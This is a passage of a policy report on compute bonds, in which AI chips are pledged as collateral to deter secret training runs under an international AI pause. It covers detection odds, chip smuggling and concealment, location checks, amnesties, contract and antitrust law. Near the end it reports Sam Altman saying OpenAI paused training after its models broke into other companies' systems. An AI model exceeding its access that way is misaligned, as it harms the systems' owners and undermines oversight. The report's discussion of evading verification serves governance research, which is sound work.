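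Breakout time will change. Parshall allows two years for inspections because, under a strict pause, a secret run longer than that wouldn't be worth starting. A later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. At today's rate of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Better methods could also shorten a run already under way. If they cut the computation it needed by three-quarters, the same hidden sites would finish in six months instead of two years, and an inspection programme with a 95% chance of finding them over two years would have only a 53% chance of finding them in time.

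The parties could set the limit well below the level they fear. That would lengthen the breakout time, particularly if AI systems close to the dangerous level would help the cheater build the next ones. But a lower limit is harder to verify, as the figures for hidden sites and power readings show. The limit would have to be low enough to leave time for a response and high enough for inspectors to enforce.

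### What could support an estimate of detection probability?

This report has so far used an invented figure of 50% for the chance of catching a violation. Nobody can yet replace it with a measured one, although some parts of it are easier to estimate than others. The arithmetic of random sampling is reliable. Laboratory tests, such as those on power use, can show how much computing work a particular instrument might miss. Parshall's estimates use real data about buildings but depend on assumptions about how a cheat would behave.

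Past cases can show which detection methods work, as in British Columbia, but their usefulness is limited because nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed.

The most direct evidence would come from trials in which one team hid chips or extra work and another tried to find them. Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and adversarial testing among the work still to be done. If inspectors in such a trial found 16 of 20 hidden clusters, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A real state might also hide things better than the test team.

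Combining the layers can lead to overconfidence about detection. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if they failed independently. They would catch only half if they all missed the same violations, for example because one well-run security operation could defeat all three. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". That seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, because a small, loyal team could frustrate them all.

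A verifier also has to prove what it finds. An intelligence agency might be certain that a cluster exists and still refuse to show the panel how it knows. If the verifier found 80% of violations and could prove 60% of those, the detection probability for the bond would be 48%, not far above the 42% required in the earlier example.

### When verification is very good or very poor

The table shows how the smallest bond that deters cheating changes with the chance of detection. It uses the earlier example, with a $20 billion gain from cheating and a 2% risk of wrongful forfeiture. The developer in that example would post at most $50 billion.

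| Chance of detection | Smallest bond if the cheat keeps its gain | Smallest bond if detection always comes in time to prevent the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $667bn | $633bn |
| 30% | $71.4bn | $50bn |
| 50% | $41.7bn | $20.8bn |
| 80% | $25.6bn | $5.1bn |
| 95% | $21.5bn | $1.1bn |

If the chance of detecting a violation were 5%, no developer would post enough compute to deter one, and early detection would hardly help because it would happen so rarely. A bond might even do harm by making an agreement look safer than it is. The parties would do better to spend their money on inspection.

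If the chance of detection is 95% and violations are detected early, a bond of $1.1 billion is enough. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so a developer could post it in cash, without anyone having to ship or lock chips. Ending the agreement might be punishment enough without a bond, if the other parties were sure to do it.

Pledged chips are most useful when inspectors catch perhaps a third to four-fifths of violations, some of them too late. The bond then has to be worth tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot of cash to lock away, but pledging chips is more manageable because the developer can keep using them.

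## Would a bond lead developers to hide or fake compute?

Setting a bond as a share of a developer's chips prevents dilution, but it also gives the developer a reason to hide chips, because declaring fewer means pledging less. The developer also keeps the hidden chips' computing power without inspectors knowing about it.

### What hiding a chip is worth

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a million chips and must pledge a fifth of them. It values each chip at $210,000, about six years' rent at $4 an hour, so the pledge is worth $42 billion, slightly above the $41.7 billion minimum in the earlier example. As before, the carrying cost is 8% a year and the risk of wrongful forfeiture is 2%. Declaring one more chip adds $42,000 to the bond and costs the developer $4,200 a year, about 12% of what the chip could earn in rent.

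Now suppose the developer hides 200,000 chips. The table compares a bond based on the chips it declares with one based on the chips manufacturers recorded selling to it.

| | Bond on declared chips | Bond on chips recorded at sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chips declared | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chips pledged | 160,000 | 200,000 |
| Value of the bond | $33.6bn | $42bn |
| Yearly saving from hiding | $0.84bn | None |
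| Cheating compared with honesty | $4.7bn better | $0.2bn worse |

The last row assumes that cheating brings in $20 billion and that the verifier proves half of all violations. With the smaller bond, a developer that cheats expects to lose $16.8 billion and pays $2.7 billion in carrying costs, for a net gain of about $0.5 billion. An honest developer with the full bond has a net loss of $4.2 billion. With the bond based on sales, the developer that cheats has a net loss of about $4.4 billion.

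Sales records also help inspectors detect cheating, because the records would show a million chips where inspectors find only 800,000. If that gap raised the chance of detection from 50% to 60%, cheating would be about $4.4 billion worse for the developer than honesty.

A developer with no plan to break the training limit might still hide chips to save the $0.84 billion, but it is much easier to deter. If hiding a cluster that large forfeits the whole bond, hiding it just to save money doesn't pay once the chance of being caught is above 4.5% a year.

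### Collateral that isn't what it seems

A developer could also declare chips that are worthless, or that it has no right to pledge. Counting boxes is a poor defence against this. In March 2026 the US Justice Department alleged that a group diverting AI servers to China had displayed thousands of non-working replicas to the compliance team of the manufacturer, Super Micro. Prosecutors say the group diverted about $510 million of real servers in a few weeks of 2025. One defendant has pleaded guilty, while a Super Micro co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

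| Problem | Check | What the check costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or obsolete chips | Performance tests on chips that inspectors pick at random | Interrupts work, and a chip can fail the day after |
| The same chips pledged twice | A register of serial numbers that lists every claim on each chip | Reveals the developer's borrowing, and misses claims that nobody registers |
| Borrowed chips | A title search and the owner's written consent | Slow for a developer that leases most of its chips |
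| An inflated stock | Counts at all sites on the same day, matched to sales records | Expensive, and shows rivals where the chips are |

Performance tests need only a small sample of the pledged chips. If a tenth of them don't work, testing 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty chip. Setting the bond in units of computing power also removes most of the benefit of pledging obsolete chips, because the developer would have to pledge more of them.

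Double pledging is an old problem in lending. In 2014, banks discovered that a metals trader at the Chinese port of Qingdao had pledged the same metal to several lenders. American lenders reduce this risk by filing public notices of their claims on a borrower's equipment, and whoever files first usually gets paid first. For a compute bond, the custodian's claim would need to rank first, because a lender with an earlier claim could take the chips when the developer was supposed to forfeit them.

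If a developer pledged leased chips, the penalty for its conduct would fall mainly on their owners. Anthropic, for example, leases many of its systems. If it pledged those chips without the owners' consent and then forfeited them, it would lose only the use of them, and the owners could sue to get them back.

A developer has a reason to overstate its chip stock if the agreement gives larger developers more votes or a higher training limit. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty based their quotas largely on existing fleets, and Japan fought to have the battleship *Mutsu* counted as finished. A bond set as a share of declared chips discourages exaggeration, because the developer would have to pledge one real chip for every five it claimed. Giving more votes to developers that declare more chips could offset some of the reason to hide chips, though probably not for a developer that wanted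 them for a secret training run.

### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

American export controls offer the best evidence on how well anyone can keep track of chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have made a lot of money evading the rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that the true total is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If those chips were all in one place, they could perform 10^27 operations in about 18 days, but they are spread among many buyers.

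Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways, first from chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and then from the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The two methods gave roughly 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute is discovered, with a central guess of 25% informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

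A 25% chance of detection would be too low for any bond in the earlier example, which needed at least 42%. Inspectors under an AI agreement should do better, because they could enter data centres that American officials can't. But a government might help to hide the chips, and in China it is already legal to sell chips that the United States has banned from export there.

Sales records can help reveal missing compute, as they did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at the company's sites. This exposed a gap of about 50,000 GPUs, though no one had seen them leave. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the research group C4ADS, similarly uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes into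 China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

A gap in the records does not prove a violation, since some missing chips might be in a warehouse or awaiting repair. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in his Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. An indictment unsealed in December 2026 alleges that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf did divert them, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). An unexplained gap might therefore justify suspending pledged chips, but not taking them permanently.

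### Can the chips report where they are?

A chip can give good evidence of its location by replying quickly to a request from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals passed. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

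The method gives little information about chips in transit or in storage, as Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, so a developer could build up a hidden stock of chips that have never answered a signal. It also relies on a secret key inside each chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Key extraction is a bigger worry for an agreement between states than for efforts to catch ordinary smugglers.

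Nvidia has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that can check a chip's location and identity. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the tool. It monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), a very small part of the world's stock, which was around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia says the cryptographic check that a chip is genuine works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

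American law doesn't yet require location checks. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), but Congress hasn't passed it. The version Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman objects that a company could prepare for the periodic inspections the bill allows, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice.

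The bill's larger limitation for a compute bond is that it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it wouldn't register chips in American data centres. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to pledge a share of its chips if its American rivals could state how many they had without verification.

### Collecting the pledge when the chip is sold

The parties could require manufacturers to send every fifth chip straight to the custodian, so that the bond wouldn't depend on what the developer declares. The developer would still own those chips and use them remotely, but it couldn't delay top-ups or shrink its bond by hiding chips later.

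Manufacturers could instead collect a cash deposit on each chip. The custodian would hold the money and refund it once inspectors had watched the chip being destroyed. To match the $42 billion bond, the deposit would have to be $42,000 a chip, which is more than an H100 cost in 2025. Locking up that much cash would also cost an honest developer far more than pledging chips it could keep using.

A smaller deposit would work better for keeping the register accurate. At $5,000 a chip, the developer in the example would tie up $5 billion, at a cost of $400 million a year. It would lose only $1 billion by hiding 200,000 chips, so the deposit couldn't replace the bond. But the deposit would give the developer a reason to report broken chips, which would otherwise make real gaps in the register harder to see. If 9% of chips fail each year, inspectors would have to certify about 250 a day for this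 one developer, so they would probably collect them in batches. A developer that lost chips to theft or fire would also lose the deposit on them, unless it could prove what had happened.

The company that buys chips isn't always the one that uses them. If Google bought chips and rented them to Anthropic, a pledge collected at sale would put Google's property at risk, not Anthropic's. The register would therefore need to record who uses each large cluster as well as who owns it, and cloud companies would have to report changes. This would burden honest customers. A sales executive at a server company told Martin that new American rules on remote access were already putting vetted customers in Malaysia through "an entirely new layer of compliance".

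IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining timed location signals with a central register, which would cover some of the weaknesses of each. The register would list the chips that should respond, and the signals would help show which had moved. Governments may not have the staff to follow up every discrepancy. Avellar suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the checking for export controls, though no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar adds that methods tested this way could later support AI agreements.

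### Penalties and pardons for undeclared clusters

The simplest remedy is to take the whole bond for any undeclared cluster. The main risk to honest developers is that they would lose the bond through bad bookkeeping. A company with a million chips that lost track of one in 10,000 would be missing 100, far more than the 16 that the MIRI draft allows outside declared sites. That is a good reason to take only part of the bond for a small cluster, as in the earlier schedule of penalties.

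Total forfeiture for hiding chips would also mean that a developer that had already hidden a large cluster had nothing more to lose by training a forbidden model on it. The agreement should give such a developer a way to come back into compliance.

An amnesty could let a developer declare hidden chips without losing its existing bond. The developer would have to come forward before anyone accused it, pledge the usual share of those chips, and pay a fee larger than what it saved by hiding them. In the example, hiding saved $4,200 per chip a year, so a developer that hid 200,000 chips for two years should pay more than $1.68 billion. The amnesty should cover only the failure to declare. Otherwise a developer could finish a forbidden model on hidden chips and then keep its bond by declaring them.

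People seem to come forward under tax amnesties when they think they are about to be caught. In 2009, the year the Swiss bank UBS agreed to hand over customers' names, the US Internal Revenue Service began offering reduced penalties to Americans with secret foreign accounts. About 56,000 people used the programmes and paid $11.1 billion. Disclosures peaked at around 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 in 2017, and the agency closed the main programme in 2018. An amnesty for chips would therefore probably work best just after manufacturers opened their sales records. If the parties kept renewing it, developers might wait for the next one.

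If an agreement included China, the United States would have to promise from the start not to act against owners who declared smuggled chips. Hundreds of thousands of the chips in China may be smuggled, and their owners won't register them if that gives the United States evidence for sanctions or for demanding the chips back. An amnesty would reward people who broke US export controls, and some members of Congress would surely object, but without one, the agreement would begin with a large hidden stock of chips that nobody has pledged.

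### Paying people who report hidden chips

Rewards for whistleblowers could make it harder to hide a cluster. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. In other industries, they exposed 14%. The size of the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care may differ in other ways.

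A reward could considerably raise the chance that someone reports even a small secret project. In the earlier example of 50 insiders, if a reward raised each person's yearly chance of reporting a violation from 1% to 3%, the chance of at least one report in a year would rise from 39% to 78%. Nobody has measured how a reward would affect people working on a secret AI project.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same percentages of a $42 billion bond would be $4.2 billion to $12.6 billion. Rewards that large would tempt people to invent violations. Even $10 million could be too much for reporting a small cluster. Someone could buy 17 H100s for about $530,000, plant them and report them, and would expect a profit if the panel was fooled more than about 5% of the time. The reward should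 therefore depend on how serious the violation is, and the panel should pay only after inspectors have traced the chips to the developer through purchase, payment or power records.

The SEC also receives far more tips than it rewards. In the year to September 2024 it received about 25,000, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and it made awards to 47 people. An AI verifier would have to sort through a similar number of tips without switching off honest developers' chips each time it received one. If the custodian destroys forfeited chips, it will also need a separate cash fund to pay informants, which each developer could pay into when it posts its bond.

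Congress is considering a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report chip smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026), and it is now with the House. The bill would also protect people who report export control violations, as Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) explains. An American law can't protect an engineer inside a secret Chinese project or a secret American government project.

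### Chips that never reach the register

All these remedies work best when manufacturers report every chip they sell. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because so few companies can make the chips. But some of those companies may be outside the agreement or controlled by a government that wants to cheat. CNAS counts Huawei's Ascend chips, made in China, among the country's sources of AI compute, and these chips would not appear in Nvidia's sales records.

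If China joined the agreement, inspectors would need access to the factories that make Ascend chips, and China would presumably demand the same access to the factories that supply Nvidia. Inspectors could count finished chips as they left the production line and compare the totals with the materials going in. If China stayed out, a bond based on sales could still bind American developers, but they would bear its cost while their Chinese competitors had made no such commitment.

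## Could companies bind themselves by contract, or would it take governments?

Two AI companies could sign a contract pledging their chips as collateral, but they would probably need a government's help to make a large enough bond legal and enforceable. Two governments wouldn't need anyone's permission, but no court could make either of them give up its chips.

### The SpaceX lease

The closest real arrangement to a compute bond is a lease between Anthropic and SpaceX, which has a competing AI business. In May 2026 Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months earlier SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil". He now wrote that its staff had impressed him, but that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The programmer Simon Willison presumed in *Notes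 on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

It is unclear whether the contract contains this condition. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release left it out. Willison reproduced the passage about the deal from SpaceX's May share filing. It lists a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and a right for either side to leave with 90 days' notice, but contains nothing about harm to humanity. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. His description roughly fits the final prospectus, under which neither side could give notice for the first three months.

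The contract isn't public. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX had argued to regulators that it didn't need to file the agreements, partly because either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". The deal has since grown. In October Anthropic reported that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips arrive in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) notes that the total is a ceiling. The earliest either side can give notice is now January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

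Losing these chips would cost Anthropic about $3.3 billion a month, even after it stopped paying $3.1 billion a month in rent, based on the earlier estimate that it earns $2.07 for each dollar it spends on compute. If it found no replacement for a little over a year, it would lose as much as the $41.7 billion bond in the earlier example. Replacing the chips could be slow because, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the SpaceX leases could end before Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives.

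But a penalty deters bad behaviour only if a company can avoid it by behaving well. SpaceX will soon be able to end the leases for any reason, so Anthropic could do nothing wrong and still lose the chips. Gene Munster, an investor who spoke to Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk, who "can change his mind". If none of that 20% risk depended on Anthropic's conduct, the risk of wrongful forfeiture would be about 10.6% a year, nearly three times the limit in the earlier example.

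Musk's condition is also much vaguer than the thresholds Anthropic found unworkable in its own policy. Some people think building more powerful AI harms humanity whatever the developer's intentions, and by their standard Anthropic met the condition when it signed. SpaceX, a competitor of Anthropic, would monitor compliance, rule on any breach and hold the compute.

If SpaceX reclaimed the chips, it could set back a rival and use them for its own model, Grok, or rent them to somebody else. But it has a strong reason not to, because it now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Colossus 1 may also be less useful for Grok than its size suggests, because SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres (Constantin,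 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Still, when reports in November suggested that Anthropic might stop renting in 2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力*). That may have been bravado, but if chips were scarce enough for SpaceX to find another tenant immediately, it would lose very little by evicting Anthropic.

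A lease could be the basis of a proper bond. The parties would replace harm to humanity as the trigger with an event such as a training run above 10^27 FLOP, and a neutral panel would decide whether it had happened. SpaceX would give up its right to leave on 90 days' notice and would have to keep forfeited chips out of its own AI work. It would also have to pledge chips of its own, since under the lease it loses nothing if it races ahead itself.

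### Would a court enforce a bond between rivals?

Suppose companies A and B write their training limit into a contract under American law, and each pledges chips. American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause meant to punish a breach. The parties can fix damages in advance, but the amount has to be reasonable compared with the expected or actual loss.

This rule is awkward for a bond, which has to exceed the loss from one violation to make up for undetected violations. Suppose A would gain $20 billion by cheating and B would lose the same amount. If the verifier has a 50% chance of catching a violation and a 2% chance of wrongly reporting one, the bond would have to be about $41.7 billion to deter A. A court might let B collect $20 billion, but probably not $41.7 billion. With a $20 billion bond, A would expect to forfeit only $9.6 billion more by cheating than by complying, which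 is less than it would gain. That bond would deter A only if the verifier caught every violation and never made a mistake.

Courts allow more leeway when a loss is hard to estimate, as B's would be. English law looks more promising. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that a clause is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. It upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, even though the operator had lost no money as a result. Rival AI developers have a stronger interest in deterring violations than a car park operator does, but they would need a judge to uphold a much larger sum.

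Companies also have a remedy that states lack. If B could prove that A was in the middle of a forbidden run, a court could order A to stop and fine it for every day it disobeyed, but this would not help once the run was over.

### Lenders and bankruptcy

An ordinary pledge of equipment wouldn't lead to forfeiture. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a creditor that seizes collateral normally sells it, takes what the borrower owes and returns the rest. The borrower can't sign away its right to the surplus in advance. If A's violation had cost B $20 billion, B couldn't have $45 billion of A's chips destroyed. A and B might do better to transfer their chips outright to a trust, which would let each company use them as long as it kept to the limit. A court could still decide to treat the trust as a pledge.

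A lender's claim on the chips could rank ahead of the custodian's even if the custodian filed first. A lender that pays for new equipment can usually gain priority over earlier claims on that equipment by filing within 20 days of delivery. If a developer borrowed from a bank to buy the chips for its yearly top-up, the custodian would need the bank to agree in writing that the bank's claim ranks behind the custodian's.

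A developer could also file for bankruptcy, which in the United States automatically stops creditors from seizing its property. A company that expected to lose its case might file before the panel reached a verdict and keep its chips running during the legal dispute. A trust offers some protection, because the chips no longer belong to the company. But creditors can ask a court to undo a transfer made in the previous two years if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. They would argue that a promise was too little in return for $45 billion of chips.

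Governments are in a stronger position, because bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a public authority from enforcing its regulations. The US Bankruptcy Code gives the same exemption to organisations that exercise authority under the treaty banning chemical weapons. Congress could extend the exemption to the verifier of an AI agreement by changing a few words.

### Agreeing not to compete

Competition law is the most serious obstacle, because it could make the training limit illegal with or without a bond. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to restrict their output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

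A and B would argue that they had limited a dangerous activity and were still competing on everything else. A court might weigh that argument, since computation is an input to research and not a product. But safety has been a poor defence in the past. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition.

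Agreements to hold back technology can also be illegal. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI developers would have a much better justification than the carmakers, whose agreement made their cars dirtier than they needed to be.

Adding a bond might make the agreement look even more like a cartel. Members of the European steel cartel of 1926 paid into a common fund, and the cartel fined them $4 for each ton they produced above their quotas.

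*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer should pause when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should pause related work until suitable precautions are in place. It considers voluntary, contractual and legally required versions, and identifies antitrust law as an obstacle. Geoff Penington of OpenAI also mentioned antitrust when he signed the July 2026 employees' statement on slowing AI, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

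In one of Alaga and Schuett's versions, a single auditor tests every developer's models. A neutral trustee could play a similar role for a bond, and each company would sign a contract only with the trustee. This would keep each company's secrets from the others and prevent the companies from judging one another. It wouldn't avoid competition law, because courts can treat separate contracts with the same middleman as one agreement if each company signs on the understanding that the others will too.

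### What a government could do for them

The simplest form of approval is a letter from the US Justice Department stating that it doesn't intend to sue, but customers or state governments could still sue.

The Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement can last five years, which is long enough for a useful bond. But Congress designed the Act to increase production, and opponents would certainly challenge its use to limit it.

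A new law would be safest. It could require every large developer to post chips with a trustee before starting a big training run, much as coal companies must post a bond before they mine. The developers wouldn't have to reach an agreement with each other, and neither the contract rule against penalties nor bankruptcy would be much of a problem for the regulator. The regulator might still have to respect the constitutional ban on excessive fines. In 1998 the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping the whole $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country, because the penalty was grossly out of proportion to the offence. A developer that lost $45 billion for forgetting to report one rack of chips would have a similar complaint, which is another reason to use a graduated schedule.

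Developers might not want to give the government power over their bonded chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model, under a policy with few published rules. A government that can do this could probably run a bonding scheme, but a developer that had faced such restrictions would want an independent panel to decide whether it lost its chips.

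An American law couldn't bind a developer in China. Both governments would have to permit, and probably enforce, any bond between American and Chinese companies, so it would amount to an agreement between states.

### States have no court above them

States can agree to whatever penalty they like, unconstrained by contract law or antitrust, but the penalty is hard to enforce. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and in the 1980s the United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's judgment in a case brought by Nicaragua. A court might order a company to hand over its chips, but a state would face such an order only if it had agreed to the court's jurisdiction, and it could still ignore the order. Whether a bond posted by a state can be enforced therefore depends almost entirely on who has custody of the chips.

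A 1981 settlement between Iran and the United States is a useful precedent involving money. That January, Iran released its American hostages, and the United States released Iranian assets it had frozen. As part of the settlement, $1 billion of Iran's money went into a security account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims against Iran. A tribunal in The Hague, with three members chosen by each country and three from elsewhere, decided the claims. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million.

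The account reliably compensated American claimants, who eventually received more than $2 billion, but Iran did not keep it topped up. The balance fell below the minimum in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had failed to meet its obligation but did not order it to pay. The United States also controlled the money before the negotiations started, whereas a compute bond would require a state to hand over chips that it still controlled.

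When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which reminded governments that keeping assets abroad is risky. The reserves weren't a bond, because Russia had never pledged them as security for a promise. But a Chinese official asked to send chips to another country would probably think of the freeze.

A government would also have to obtain the chips, since private companies own most of those in the United States. If the US government pledged Google's chips and then broke the agreement, Google would demand compensation, and taxpayers would bear the loss, not the officials who decided to cheat.

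A state that pledges chips can lose them for its own violations and for those of its companies, so it has a reason to police those companies. This is a big advantage over a company's bond, which does nothing to stop the company's government from running a secret project of its own.

### Unequal stocks and countries that stay out

The Epoch AI estimates mentioned earlier imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 9% of the world's total. Suppose the United States has 20 million, China has 2 million and both stocks double every year. The table compares two ways of setting the pledges, using the earlier method of converting lost chips into lost time.

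| Rule | US pledge | Chinese pledge | US setback | Chinese setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 400,000 | 400,000 | 11 days | 118 days |
| Equal shares | 4 million | 400,000 | 118 days | 118 days |

Pledging equal amounts of compute would barely restrain the United States, which has ten times as much as China. Pledging equal shares looks fairer, but it would preserve that lead, and China might not want to sign. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five for Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

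Equal shares also don't guarantee equal deterrence, because one side may have more to gain from cheating. A country that is behind might see a secret training run as its only chance to catch up, while the leader might think one more run would put it permanently out of reach. Negotiators would have to base each side's pledge on how much it could gain by cheating, and each side would have an interest in understating that gain.

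Countries outside the agreement would have nothing at stake, and a developer that disliked the limit could move to one of them. Members could respond by refusing to sell chips to outsiders. That threat would be serious now, because few countries can make advanced chips, but it would weaken as more learned how.

### American leverage over chips in the Gulf

The United States already uses access to chips to influence other countries. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, or their equivalent. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. If either passed its chips to China, the US government could refuse to license further sales.

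As with a bond, the buyer risks losing compute if it breaks its promises. The prospect of getting American technology seems to have changed behaviour. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems around the time Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

The United States posts no collateral of its own, and it alone decides whether the buyer has complied. It can also add conditions unrelated to security. In 2025, American officials linked some approvals for the Emirates to Emirati investment in the United States. A compute bond would be open to the same abuse if one party alone decided whether the other had complied.

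The arrangement's main threat is to cut off future chips. Those already delivered are in the Gulf, on territory the host government controls, although Washington could order American companies to stop running or supporting them. The arrangement therefore resembles a pledge of future deliveries. It can work when one country depends on another for its chips, but it would work much less well against China, which makes its own.

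### Is anyone offering to be bound?

Leading developers now say publicly that they may need to slow down together. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a proposal for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. If such tools existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic also planned discussions with governments and other AI companies, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as extremely complex arms control, since developers in several countries would have to agree.

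The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down. By one count Mowshowitz quoted, the signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI division. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX was conspicuously missing. By that measure SpaceX, which can already take chips away from Anthropic, has shown the least interest in a mutual arrangement.

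OpenAI endorsed the statement and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its models broke into other companies' systems. But OpenAI's endorsement doesn't include a conditional promise like Anthropic's, so it would be hard to say what rivals would have to do before OpenAI was obliged to slow down.

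A September letter from politicians, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent verification. The letter presents this as an addition to government action. Without legal protection, though, the companies would bear the antitrust risk themselves.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with a follow-up in November. The dialogue is the most relevant of these steps because only those two governments could arrange a bond covering developers in both countries, but it is still far from an exchange of collateral.

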